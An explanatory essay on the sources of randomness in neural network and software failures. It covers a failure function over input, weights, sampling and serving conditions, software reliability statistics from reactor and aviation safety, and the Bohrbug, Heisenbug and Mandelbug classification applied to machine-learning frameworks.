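# Sources of randomness in neural network failures: inputs, sampling and training seeds

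## What can vary when a neural network fails

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers obtain these numbers by training the program on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Neural networks write text, recognise images and increasingly carry out tasks for companies. Many of their failures look random. A system can handle one request correctly and a similar one badly, or answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. This randomness has several sources, which act at different times, and a remedy for one can fail to fix another.

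An AI agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text) combined with software that lets it take actions, such as searching an order database. In one task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for such agents, a shopper wants to return a steel water bottle that cost 54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The exchange would save her 41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and refund 54.04 to her credit card. Suppose that a shop's agent works out both figures and then refunds 41.64.

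Companies already hand such decisions to software. Amazon Web Services announced on 30 November 2026 that its customer-service agents can verify an order, confirm that the wrong item arrived and issue the refund (Wheatley, *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, 2026). The agent passes the case to a person only if the refund exceeds a limit the company approved in advance or the case needs human judgement. An agent could therefore issue a wrong refund below the limit before any employee sees it.

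What would have to change for the agent to have refunded the right amount?

### Four quantities and one function

There are four possible answers.

- A different input, x. The input is everything the system receives on one occasion of use: the shopper's messages, the shop's instructions to the agent, the order records. Had the shopper asked only about the bottle, the agent might have refunded 54.04.
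- Different weights, w. The weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine what a network computes. A second network, trained in the same way from a different random start, might have handled this very request correctly.
- A different sampling draw, s. Language models usually choose each piece of an answer partly by lot, and the sampling draw is the random numbers that decide the choice. A second attempt at the same request might have gone well.
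- Different serving conditions, e. These are the hardware, the software and the server load at the moment of the call. They can alter the network's arithmetic very slightly, and occasionally that is enough to alter the answer.

A single function can express all of this:

F(x, w, s, e) = 1 if the system fails, and 0 if it succeeds.

F is deterministic. Anyone who could restore all four quantities exactly and rerun the computation would get the same refund of 41.64 every time. The only randomness is in how the four quantities get their values.

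*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, makes the same point about a single use of a language model. Let S be the agent's current state, P the probabilities that the network assigns to possible next pieces of text, and D the procedure that picks from them. If the state of the random number generator is unspecified, the output Y is a sample from a distribution, written Y ~ D(P(· | S)). If the generator has a definite state R, and the weights, the text and the numerical environment stay the same, the output is Y = D(P(· | S), R), an ordinary function with one result. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ only in what is assumed to be known.

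The question about the refund can have several correct answers. Perhaps another sampling draw, a plainer message, or a network from another training run would each have produced 54.04. In each case, changing one argument of F while keeping the other three fixed would change its value from 1 to 0. A particular failure may therefore have no single source, but an investigator can establish which changes would have prevented it.

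Whether F equals 0 or 1 also depends on a rule for what counts as failure, which somebody has to set beforehand. Yao and colleagues use two checks, each scored 0 or 1, and multiply the scores to get r, so F = 1 − r. The first checks whether the shop's database ends up in the one correct state, and the second checks whether the agent's messages contain the necessary information, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The wording of the conversation can otherwise vary without affecting the score. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) takes a similar view of business software: differences between runs matter when they affect properties relevant to the process. Such rules can miss failures. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could breach the shop's policy by filing the return without the shopper's explicit confirmation and still receive full marks.

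### Weights and training runs

A neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in connected layers. A weight is the strength of one connection (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, which gradually improves its performance. A training run is one complete pass through this procedure, from the starting weights to the finished ones. For the largest models, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the result in further stages.

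Developers typically start training from random weights and present the examples in a shuffled order. The training seed is the number that starts the random generator used in training, so it fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same program and examples but different training seeds will generally end with different weights. The training seed is not a separate argument of F because it can influence a failure only through the weights it helped to produce. Some training methods add more randomness, such as dropout, which sets random parts of the network's internal activity to zero during training. Hydari and Iqbal note that standard practice is to switch dropout off when the finished network is in use.

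The line between weights and input is not always obvious. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (roughly, the weights) together with its architecture, the plan by which the units connect. It defines a system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. If the shop's agent reads the refund policy as text at the start of every conversation, the policy is outside the model, and rewriting it changes x but not w. If the developer has instead trained the network on the policy, a new policy requires new weights.

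### Tokens, seeds and pseudo-random numbers

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder selects one token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

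Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example in which a support agent has four possible next tokens. (Real models would split these commands into several tokens each, which does not affect the argument.)

| Next token | Probability | Stretch of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
| Escalate the case to a person | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
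| Deny the request | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose stretch of that range contains it. With 0.41 the agent looks up the order, and with 0.70 it escalates the case. The network performs the same computation and outputs the same probabilities in both cases. The temperature setting controls how often a language model picks tokens other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, the decoder takes the most likely token and needs no random number, so s no longer affects F.

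The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic algorithm. It takes a starting number, called the seed, and computes from it a long sequence of numbers that behave like random draws for practical purposes. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

An answer produced by sampling can therefore be perfectly repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal show this for two copies of a model that have the same weights, the same text to continue and random number generators in the same state, on machines whose arithmetic agrees exactly. The copies compute the same probabilities and receive the same random number, so they select the same first token. Each copy adds that token to its text, and both generators advance by the same step. The copies are then identical again, so every later token also matches.

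A sampling seed, which starts the sequence s for an answer, is separate from the training seed, which is used only before the network is put into service. Some commercial services let customers set a sampling seed but may still offer repeatability only on a best-effort basis, because the equipment behind the service can change. In terms of F, the customer has fixed s but does not control e.

### When each quantity takes a new value

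Each trained model has its own weights, w, so every shopper who writes to the shop deals with the same w until the developer releases an updated network. Each use has a new input, and each token has a new random sampling draw. Serving conditions can change at every call, which is each time the agent's software sends text to the network and receives an output. Other requests in the same batch on the server can affect the computation, and successive calls may go to different chips, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes.

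The quantities therefore change at very different rates. If the shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests in a month, with five calls per request and 200 tokens per call, that month involves one value of w, 10,000 values of x, 50,000 sets of serving conditions and ten million random numbers. For a task with many calls, s stands for all the random numbers from the first token to the last, and e stands for the conditions at every call.

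These rates also determine what can change on a second attempt. If an employee resets the case and lets the agent try again with the same messages and records, the new attempt has a new s and probably a new e, but the same w. Further attempts therefore cannot show how a network from another training run would have handled the request.

### How one token changes a course of events

A different token in a chatbot's answer often changes only the wording, but an agent's software treats the output as an instruction. Hydari and Iqbal describe the process as a loop. The network produces an output from the agent's current state, the software translates that output into an action, and the action returns an observation that becomes part of the next state.

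In the toy example, when the random number is 0.41, the agent calls the order lookup tool, reads the price of the bottle and considers a refund. When it is 0.70, the agent calls the escalation tool, gives "refund dispute" as the reason and never opens the order record. The two runs are identical until the token that this number selects. After that token, the network is continuing two different texts and computes different probabilities for each, so the decoder could select different tokens even if every later random number were the same in both runs.

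The difference can look minor. In one of the tutorial's examples, one database query asks for records whose status is "active", and another asks for "active" or "pending". The second query is only a few tokens longer, but in the shop those tokens could determine whether a second order appears in the results, and so which price the agent refunds.

### Changed surroundings as changed input

Hydari and Iqbal sort the variability of agents into six layers. Most of them correspond to one of the four quantities.

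| Layer | Examples | Place in F(x, w, s, e) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Random draws for tokens | s |
| Model computation and serving | Batches, numerical routines, routing, model version | e, except that a new model version brings a new w |
| State and context construction | Retrieved documents, memory, list of available tools | x |
| Parsing and orchestration | Rules for reading outputs, retries, timeouts | Part of the function F itself; timeouts due to server load belong to e |
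| Tool and environment response | Live databases, web pages, clock time, user replies | x |
| Workflow or business consequence | Refund decision, customer routing | The result, from which F takes its value |

The scheme has no layer for training seeds because it covers differences between runs of a single agent, whose weights usually don't change from run to run. It leaves out how the agent would have differed if another training run had produced it.

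Databases, web pages and retrieved documents all count as input. If the shop corrects a price in its records on Monday night, Tuesday's attempt has a different input x, even if the shopper sends the same message. Fixing the sampling seed doesn't prevent such changes, so Hydari and Iqbal advise testers to freeze the agent's environment, or replay a recorded one, before they call a second run a repetition of the first.

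For an agent, x has to include the full contents of the databases and pages it can reach, along with whatever the customer would reply to each possible question. The agent's own actions determine which records it reads and which questions the customer answers. If x covered only what the agent saw, a different token early on would change x as well as s, and we could not vary one while holding the other fixed.

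In *τ-bench*, the database responds to each action in a fixed way, but a second language model plays the shopper, and its messages are also sampled. When Yao and colleagues run the same task several times, the shopper's instructions and the starting database stay the same, but the shopper's wording changes. Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from the input x, and only part of it comes from the agent's own sampling.

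## Fixed programs and uncertain inputs: software reliability theory from the 1970s

When the weights, the sampling draw and the serving conditions are all fixed, F(x, w, s, e) becomes a function of the input alone, F(x). An ordinary program likewise has fixed instructions and usually makes no random choices, so on a given input it either fails every time or never. Researchers have nevertheless tried to measure the reliability of such programs statistically since the early 1970s, as Butler and Finelli (1993) recount in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The probabilities in this work come from uncertainty about which input will arrive next.

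### Demand space, failure set and demand profile

The standard example is the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which has to shut the reactor down when it enters a potentially dangerous state. Each such occasion is a demand on the system. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) treats a demand as the whole episode, including all the temperatures, pressures and flow rates that the sensors report from one scan to the next. A demand is therefore an input x in the broad sense.

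- The demand space, D, is the set of all possible demands.
- The failure set, D_F, contains every demand that the program handles wrongly, so F(x) = 1 for each of them.
- The demand profile, Q, is a probability distribution over the demand space. Q(x) is the chance that the next demand in actual use will be x.

The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the total probability that the profile gives to the failure set:

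pfd = Σ Q(x), summed over all x in D_F.

Summing Q(x) · F(x) over the whole demand space gives the same number, because F(x) is 0 outside the failure set.

Suppose a shop uses an ordinary refund program instead of an AI agent. The program gets the amount wrong whenever the customer paid with two gift cards, which happens in 0.2% of requests, and whenever the customer paid in a foreign currency, which happens in 0.05%. No order belongs to both groups, and the program handles all other requests correctly. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.002 + 0.0005 = 0.0025. After Christmas, orders with two gift cards rise to 2% of requests. The pfd rises to 0.0205, about eight times as high, although nobody has changed the program.

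Littlewood and his co-authors also use the model to define a fault as the set of demands that leave the failure set when programmers successfully repair a program. In the shop's normal months, repairing the gift-card fault would lower the pfd by 0.002. They warn that programmers usually can't work out this reduction from the mistake itself, even when they understand it well. The sum defines the quantity that testers try to estimate. Littlewood and his co-authors don't offer it as a practical way to predict reliability, since hardly anyone has a full list of failing demands with their probabilities.

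### Deterministic faults and uncertain failures

Reliability engineers traditionally call hardware breakdowns "random" and software failures "systematic". Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers these terms very misleading. "Systematic" correctly describes only the fault mechanism, the way a fault produces a failure, because repeating the circumstances exactly repeats the failure. The failure process, the series of successes and failures that users see, is uncertain because nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. The shop's program fails on every order with two gift cards, but the manager doesn't know whether the next customer will use two.

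*Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) compares this with throwing a die. Someone who measured the die's position, speed and spin at release, along with the air currents, could calculate which face would end up on top. Without those measurements, they can still bet sensibly by giving each face a probability of one sixth.

Software failures can also be hard to reproduce, for instance because they depend on what other programs the computer is running. Littlewood sees this as one more reason to use probabilities.

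### What failure-free tests show

Testers draw n demands independently from the demand profile, and the program handles every one correctly. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p, each test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the probability of n successes is (1 − p)^n.

To rule out a pfd of 0.001 or worse, the testers can make n so large that a program this bad would have at most a 1% chance of passing every test:

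(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the required number of tests is about 4.6/p for 99% confidence and about 3/p for 95%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the rounded figures.

| pfd to rule out | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
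|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

A 99% confidence level means that if testers applied the same procedure to many programs with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 or worse, they would reject at least 99% of them. The probability that a particular program is good enough also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before testing.

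Repairing a program after it fails during testing can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. According to Littlewood, the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and start counting again from zero.

A long record without failures also supports weaker predictions than one might expect. Littlewood cites a Bayesian result, obtained by updating an initial spread of belief with evidence. After a system has run for t hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. For a system that responds to demands, suppose every probability of failure per demand between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at the start. After n successes, the chance of m further successes is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which equals one half when m = n + 1.

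### From reactors to aircraft

The protection software of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain had about 100,000 lines of code and was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001. Before licensing, engineers tested it intensively and analysed the code, but their tests were not a representative sample of real demands. Littlewood reports that the experts agreed on a weaker claim, a pfd of 0.001. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety, including a much simpler hard-wired backup, showed that 0.001 was enough. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing after licensing eventually demonstrated this figure with high confidence.

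Requirements for aircraft are far stricter. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means it runs for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. A single failure would also be weak statistical evidence of the failure rate.

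Another approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For one program, the fitted curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take an average of 340,000 years.

Testing takes this long partly because inputs arrive so quickly. A flight control system may process ten inputs a second, so the failure probability allowed for each input is tiny. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They expect few real systems to benefit, because slower systems usually need more computing time per input and someone also has to check the answers.

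Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly found no way to demonstrate the rate required for aircraft, one catastrophic failure per billion hours, before a system enters service. Even combining test results with evidence about how the developers had worked was not enough. They did not regard the requirement as excessive, because that rate still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

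Other authors later credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, below which testing is useless. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) rejects that reading. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and fast computers have made much longer simulated tests practical. With so many tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment can be trusted, including the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer is right.

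### The dispute over failure rates for software

Some engineers reject the whole approach. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Tudor (2015) told Littlewood that he had been wrong for over 30 years. Tudor argued that if a program always fails when the circumstances are exactly repeated, its execution is not a random process, and the program either works in its context of use or it doesn't. Industry standards also differ. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a table of required failure-free tests, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not accept such statistical techniques.

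Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the assumption that running a program is a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that all have the same probability of success. They give several examples in which the assumption fails.

- A program adds 1 to a stored counter on every run, and the counter overflows after 65,535. The first 65,535 runs succeed and the next one fails. By the arithmetic above, that many clean runs would seem to rule out a pfd of 0.0001 with more than 99% confidence.
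- A program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing and then fails on 29 February 2020.
- The Ariane 5 rocket accident showed that even a small change in how software is used, in this case the move from Ariane 4, can have catastrophic effects.

Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs.

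Ladkin and Littlewood had set out their conditions seven years earlier: the output must depend only on the input, each result must be independent of earlier ones, the failure probability must stay constant, and testers must detect every failure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the critics' examples break these conditions. An engineer must first define a trial, including its starting state. If the program clears its memory before each trial, the counter never overflows. If it doesn't, the trials depend on one another and the formula does not apply. In the leap-year case, the date is an input, and the testers never tried future dates. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake and do not consider it a reason to give up statistical evidence.

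The defenders are right in principle, because F(x) is deterministic but its input x is uncertain. However, the examples show that the conditions can easily fail without leaving any trace in the test record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way, and who had explicitly tried to avoid such a dependency. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Any figure for the pfd therefore depends on an engineering argument about what the program's inputs are.

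Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on strict development standards and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its requirements. They point out that in nearly 30 years of passenger service, no one has attributed the loss of an aircraft to software that followed the aviation standard but failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a statistical argument without the numbers. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that proof cannot show that the requirements themselves are right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight control software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe.

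### When each input resembles the last

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that demands are independent. Real inputs often change gradually. The temperature in a reactor, for example, is close to what it was a moment ago. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) investigated the effect of such gradual changes using two reactor shutdown programs with known faults.

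In an earlier study, Bishop's team first fed the programs unrelated random inputs, and the times between failures fitted a constant failure probability. They then used a "random walk", in which every input value moved by a small random step each cycle. The overall share of failing cycles stayed about the same, but the longer a program had run since its last failure, the less likely it was to fail on the next cycle.

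The shape of the failure set explained this. Bishop plotted slices of the input space around the failures and found that all 30 faults he analysed occupied connected regions, which he called "blobs". Just after a program recovers, the input is still close to a blob and may soon drift back in. Later, it has usually moved further away.

In one of Bishop's simulations, the fault covered 10% of the input space and the input followed a random walk, moving by at most 3% per cycle. Independent inputs would have produced an average of nine successes between failures, but the random walk produced more than 100. Once a program had run for 100 cycles without failing, the average number of further successes was over 1,000, and this figure eventually passed 5,000. A tester could therefore see thousands of cycles without a failure from a program that fails on a tenth of its possible inputs.

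Such failures come in bursts, and restarting the program helps little while the inputs stay in the same region. Bishop adds that the next failure comes sooner when conditions change quickly, so an aircraft's software would be more likely to fail during an aborted landing than in level flight.

Treating a whole episode as one demand largely solves the problem. Demands on a reactor protection system may come a year apart, so Littlewood and Strigini find it plausible that the outcomes are independent. But testers then have to simulate thousands of complete episodes, and a long recording of a single episode counts as only one demand.

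### When the tests differ from use

Test results hold for the profile the tests were drawn from. If no demand is more than c times as common in use as it was in testing, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) in use is at most c times the pfd under the test profile. If use includes demands that could not have come up in testing, there is no such limit.

Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate this with a hidden maintenance mode. Some programs stop performing their normal function when a certain combination of inputs switches them into a mode meant for the developer's staff. The operating records that a customer receives usually contain no example of this combination. If it occasionally occurs in the customer's own application, the program will occasionally fail, however long it ran without failure in the records. This can happen even if the recorded input profile and the customer's differ only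 in that combination.

Bishop later worked out how much a mismatch between test inputs and inputs in use can reduce reliability when engineers can look inside the program. He starts with a single fault that causes a failure with probability λ on each test. The chance that it stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)^T. This is largest when λ = 1/(T + 1) and always below 1/(eT), where e ≈ 2.718. If a program starts with N faults and programmers fix each one they find, the chance of failure on the next test is therefore below N/(eT). With 10 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.0004.

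In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), Bishop adjusts this bound for a new profile by comparing how often each part of the code runs in testing and in use. In his example, a program has an opening part and two branches, each ten lines long. The tests take the first branch 99% of the time, but actual use is split evenly between the two. The second branch therefore runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, and the bound for the whole program becomes 17 times worse. If the tests had been split evenly and actual use had been 99-to-1, the bound would not have changed. Testers who are unsure of the future profile therefore have a reason to spread their tests over rarely used code.

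### A trained classifier as a fixed program

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one of several categories. Once its weights are frozen after training, it fits the model of a fixed program with uncertain inputs well. It computes a score for every category and outputs the category with the highest score, without random sampling. If the hardware and software also stay unchanged, the same image always gets the same label. The failure set consists of the images that the classifier mislabels.

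The pfd of a classifier is its error rate on the images it meets in use. Classifiers seldom complete a large test without mistakes, so testers usually estimate the rate from the failures they count. If a classifier that sorts vehicles in road-camera images makes 150 mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, its estimated pfd is 1.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.24 percentage points either way.

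That margin covers only the luck of the draw. Suppose that 8,000 of the images show daylight scenes, with 40 mistakes (0.5%), and 2,000 show night scenes, with 110 mistakes (5.5%). On a road where 60% of the images come at night, the pfd would be 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 5.5% = 3.5%, far outside the margin. More generally, testers can divide the demand space into groups and calculate

pfd = Σ (share of the group in use) × (failure rate within the group).

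The calculation assumes that the night images in the test resemble those on the road. Testers can divide the groups further by weather or camera angle, but each group then has fewer test images. If they split the 10,000 images evenly into 1,000 groups, each group has ten. Even if the network gets all ten right, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on that group is at most 26%.

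Bishop's method of counting how often each part of the code runs is little help here. In a typical classifier, every image passes through the same layers, so testers have no rarely run branches to find.

Dependence between inputs is a serious problem when the images come from video. At 30 frames a second, 4,600 frames cover about two and a half minutes of one road in one kind of weather, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 4,600 independent demands.

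The profile is also harder to know for an image classifier. Ladkin notes that regulators, manufacturers and operators of nuclear plants believe, after decades of experience, that they understand the environment of a shutdown system very well. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nearly all possible combinations of them are noise that no camera will ever record. Nobody can write down the probabilities of the rest. Testers use a collection of images to approximate the profile, but it may over-represent whatever was easy to photograph. The profile can also shift after the classifier goes into service, as new vehicle models appear or a lens gets dirty.

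It is also hard to decide what counts as a failure. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this typically takes a specification complete enough to judge the output for every possible demand. Engineers can write down the conditions under which a reactor shutdown program has to act, but developers often train a network precisely because nobody can write an equivalent rule for telling a van from a truck in any picture. They rely instead on people to label the test images, and people make mistakes. If 1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will seem to fail on 1% of the images, so testers can't demonstrate a pfd of 0.001 until they recheck the labels. If the classifier makes the same mistake as the labeller, testers count a failure as a success. Careful people may also disagree about the right label for some vehicles, such as a pickup with a camper body, and the size of the failure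 set then depends on whose judgement the testers adopt.

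## Failures that disappear on retry: Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs from 1985

A fixed program gives the same result on the same input only if the conditions it runs under also stay the same. A program that has crashed often works after a restart, even when the user repeats the same request. The restart clears the program's memory, and other programs on the machine have changed state since the crash. In F(x, w, s, e), the input x is the same, but the conditions e have changed.

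### Gray's explanation of why restarting works

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) examined seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 systems made by Tandem Computers, whose machines could keep running when a part failed. Tandem supplied customers with about 4 million lines of code. Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing, which would leave several thousand bugs in each system. Yet software faults stopped a system only about once every 50 years.

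Gray conjectured that reviews, tests and months of use had removed most of the bugs that cause a failure every time. The remaining bugs needed rare circumstances, such as a brief hardware fault, a full storage area or a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. A restart returns the program to a clean state in slightly different surroundings, so the same operation will usually succeed. He called the persistent faults Bohrbugs, because they are solid like the atom in Niels Bohr's model, and the elusive ones Heisenbugs, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

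To measure this, Gray read the error logs of the spooler, a program that queues documents for printing, on several dozen systems. The spooler consisted of "fail-fast" processes, which checked their own inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stopped as soon as they detected a fault. A "brother" process then retried the operation. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the brother also failed, and as a Heisenbug if it didn't. Only one of the 132 software faults was a Bohrbug.

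The logs could contain only faults that a process had detected, so if the spooler had printed a wrong page without detecting the error, Gray's count would not have included it.

Gray also cited a study of IBM's MVS operating system, in which about 90% of software faults had a recovery routine and the routines kept the system running in 76% of those cases. He concluded that the routines made the time between failures about four times as long (1/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 4.2). If the faults without a routine always stopped the system, the factor was closer to three (1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.76) ≈ 3.2).

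A second copy of a program protects against programming mistakes only if it does something slightly different from the first. Gray considered a design in which two processors execute the same instructions in lockstep. If one processor breaks, the other carries on, but a programming mistake makes both copies fail in the same way.

### Bug reports from Apache, GNOME and MySQL

In 2000, two researchers at the University of Michigan tested Gray's conjecture on open-source software and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They selected 139 serious faults from public bug reports on the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. They used each report and the source code to judge whether the failure depended on the operating environment, which includes other software, hardware, free disk space and the timing of events.

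| Program | Faults | Independent of the environment | Dependent on a condition likely to persist | Dependent on a passing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 50 | 36 (72%) | 7 (14%) | 7 (14%) |
| GNOME | 45 | 39 (87%) | 3 (7%) | 3 (7%) |
| MySQL | 44 | 38 (86%) | 4 (9%) | 2 (5%) |

One release of Apache, for example, crashed whenever a browser submitted a very long web address, so retrying didn't help. A full disk is part of the environment, but it will usually still be full when the program retries a moment later. Only the faults in the last column, such as race conditions, tend to disappear on a plain retry.

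Gray's logs recorded events on running machines, while the Michigan researchers counted each fault once, however many failures it caused. Suppose that one race condition stops 100 machines, and one Bohrbug stops a single machine before programmers fix it. The race condition would account for 99% of the failures in a log, but 50% of the entries in a list of bugs. Users may also be less likely to report a failure that they can't reproduce. And the open-source programs were gaining new features quickly, whereas Tandem's software had probably been tested more thoroughly.

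The researchers also defined a retry more strictly, assuming that recovery would restore the program's entire state, so that only a change outside the program could help. Tandem's backup processes, however, often started from a different state. In a later study of Tandem's operating system, the backup recovered from 82% of software faults. The Michigan researchers then excluded the cases in which the backup had started from a different state, had not repeated the task, or had itself contained the fault. Only 29% of the faults still counted as transient. Much of the benefit that Gray observed may therefore have come from starting afresh rather than from a chance change outside the program.

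### Mandelbugs and the remedy for each class

Grottke and Trivedi gave the classes more careful definitions in 2007. They distinguish a fault (a mistake in the code) from an error (a wrong state inside the running system) and a failure (wrong behaviour a user can notice). A Bohrbug causes a failure every time its well-defined conditions recur. A Mandelbug, named after Benoît Mandelbrot, who studied fractals, has conditions so complex that its failures look random.

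- A long delay separates the fault from the failure. A program might store a wrong value in the morning and use it only in the afternoon. A tester who repeats the afternoon's steps sees nothing wrong.
- The failure depends on the program's surroundings within the computer, such as the operating system, other programs or the hardware. In a race condition, the operating system has to schedule the operations in an order that the programmers didn't foresee.

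Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, found signs that more factors must also coincide to trigger Mandelbugs than Bohrbugs. Testers can search for Mandelbugs by trying combinations of factors, but only if the relevant environmental conditions are present during the test.

Gray used "Heisenbug" for nearly any fault that vanishes on retry. The word originally had a narrower meaning, as the IBM database designer Bruce Lindsay explained in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay*. Open Query's *Interesting article on RDBMS & Heisenbugs* quotes his definition, "when you look, it goes away". A programmer investigating a failure typically turns on tracing, which records each step, or changes a setting. This alters the program's timing or memory layout, and the failure stops. A Heisenbug in this sense is a kind of Mandelbug,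 because investigating it changes the program's surroundings.

Aging-related bugs are another kind of Mandelbug. They make failures more likely the longer a system runs, either because small errors accumulate, as when a program never releases memory it has finished using, or because the running time itself triggers the fault. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile-defence system in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The system counted time in tenths of a second from its last start, and converting this count for its calculations introduced an error that grew with the running time. A reboot, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Four days before the attack, the project office had warned users about "very long runtimes", but nobody specified how often to reboot. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

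| Class | Remedy | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Bohrbug | Find the fault and remove it | The failure is easy to reproduce, so programmers can trace it |
| Mandelbug | Retry, or switch to a replica on another machine | The triggering conditions are unlikely to recur, or to exist on both machines |
| Aging-related bug | Restart the system before it fails | The restart clears accumulated errors and resets the running time |

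Programmers can also remove a Mandelbug once they find it. The other remedies are valuable because they work even when nobody knows where the fault is. It is much less certain how often they work, because by 2007 published estimates of the share of Mandelbugs among faults found after release ranged from 15% to 80%.

### Faults in machine learning frameworks

Du, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks*, applied Grottke and Trivedi's classes to bugs in TensorFlow, MXNet and PaddlePaddle, three software packages for building and training neural networks. The study extended the team's earlier work on TensorFlow alone. They read 3,555 reports that developers had labelled as bugs and found that fewer than half described actual bugs.

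| Framework | Actual bugs | Bohrbugs | Aging-related bugs | Other Mandelbugs | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 953 | 78.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| MXNet | 391 | 69.1% | 8.7% | 20.5% | 1.8% |
| PaddlePaddle | 208 | 73.1% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 4.3% |

For comparison, Du and colleagues cite Bohrbug shares of 55.8% for the Linux kernel, 65.2% for Android and 56.6% for MySQL. They suggest that the frameworks have more Bohrbugs because frameworks gain new features quickly and are hard to test, since developers often don't know what output to expect. The MySQL figure is far below the 86% of faults that the Michigan study classed as environment-independent, so these shares depend heavily on which reports are chosen and how the bugs are defined. The frameworks' Mandelbug shares may be too low, because developers close some reports when they can't reproduce the failure, and Du and colleagues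 counted those reports as invalid.

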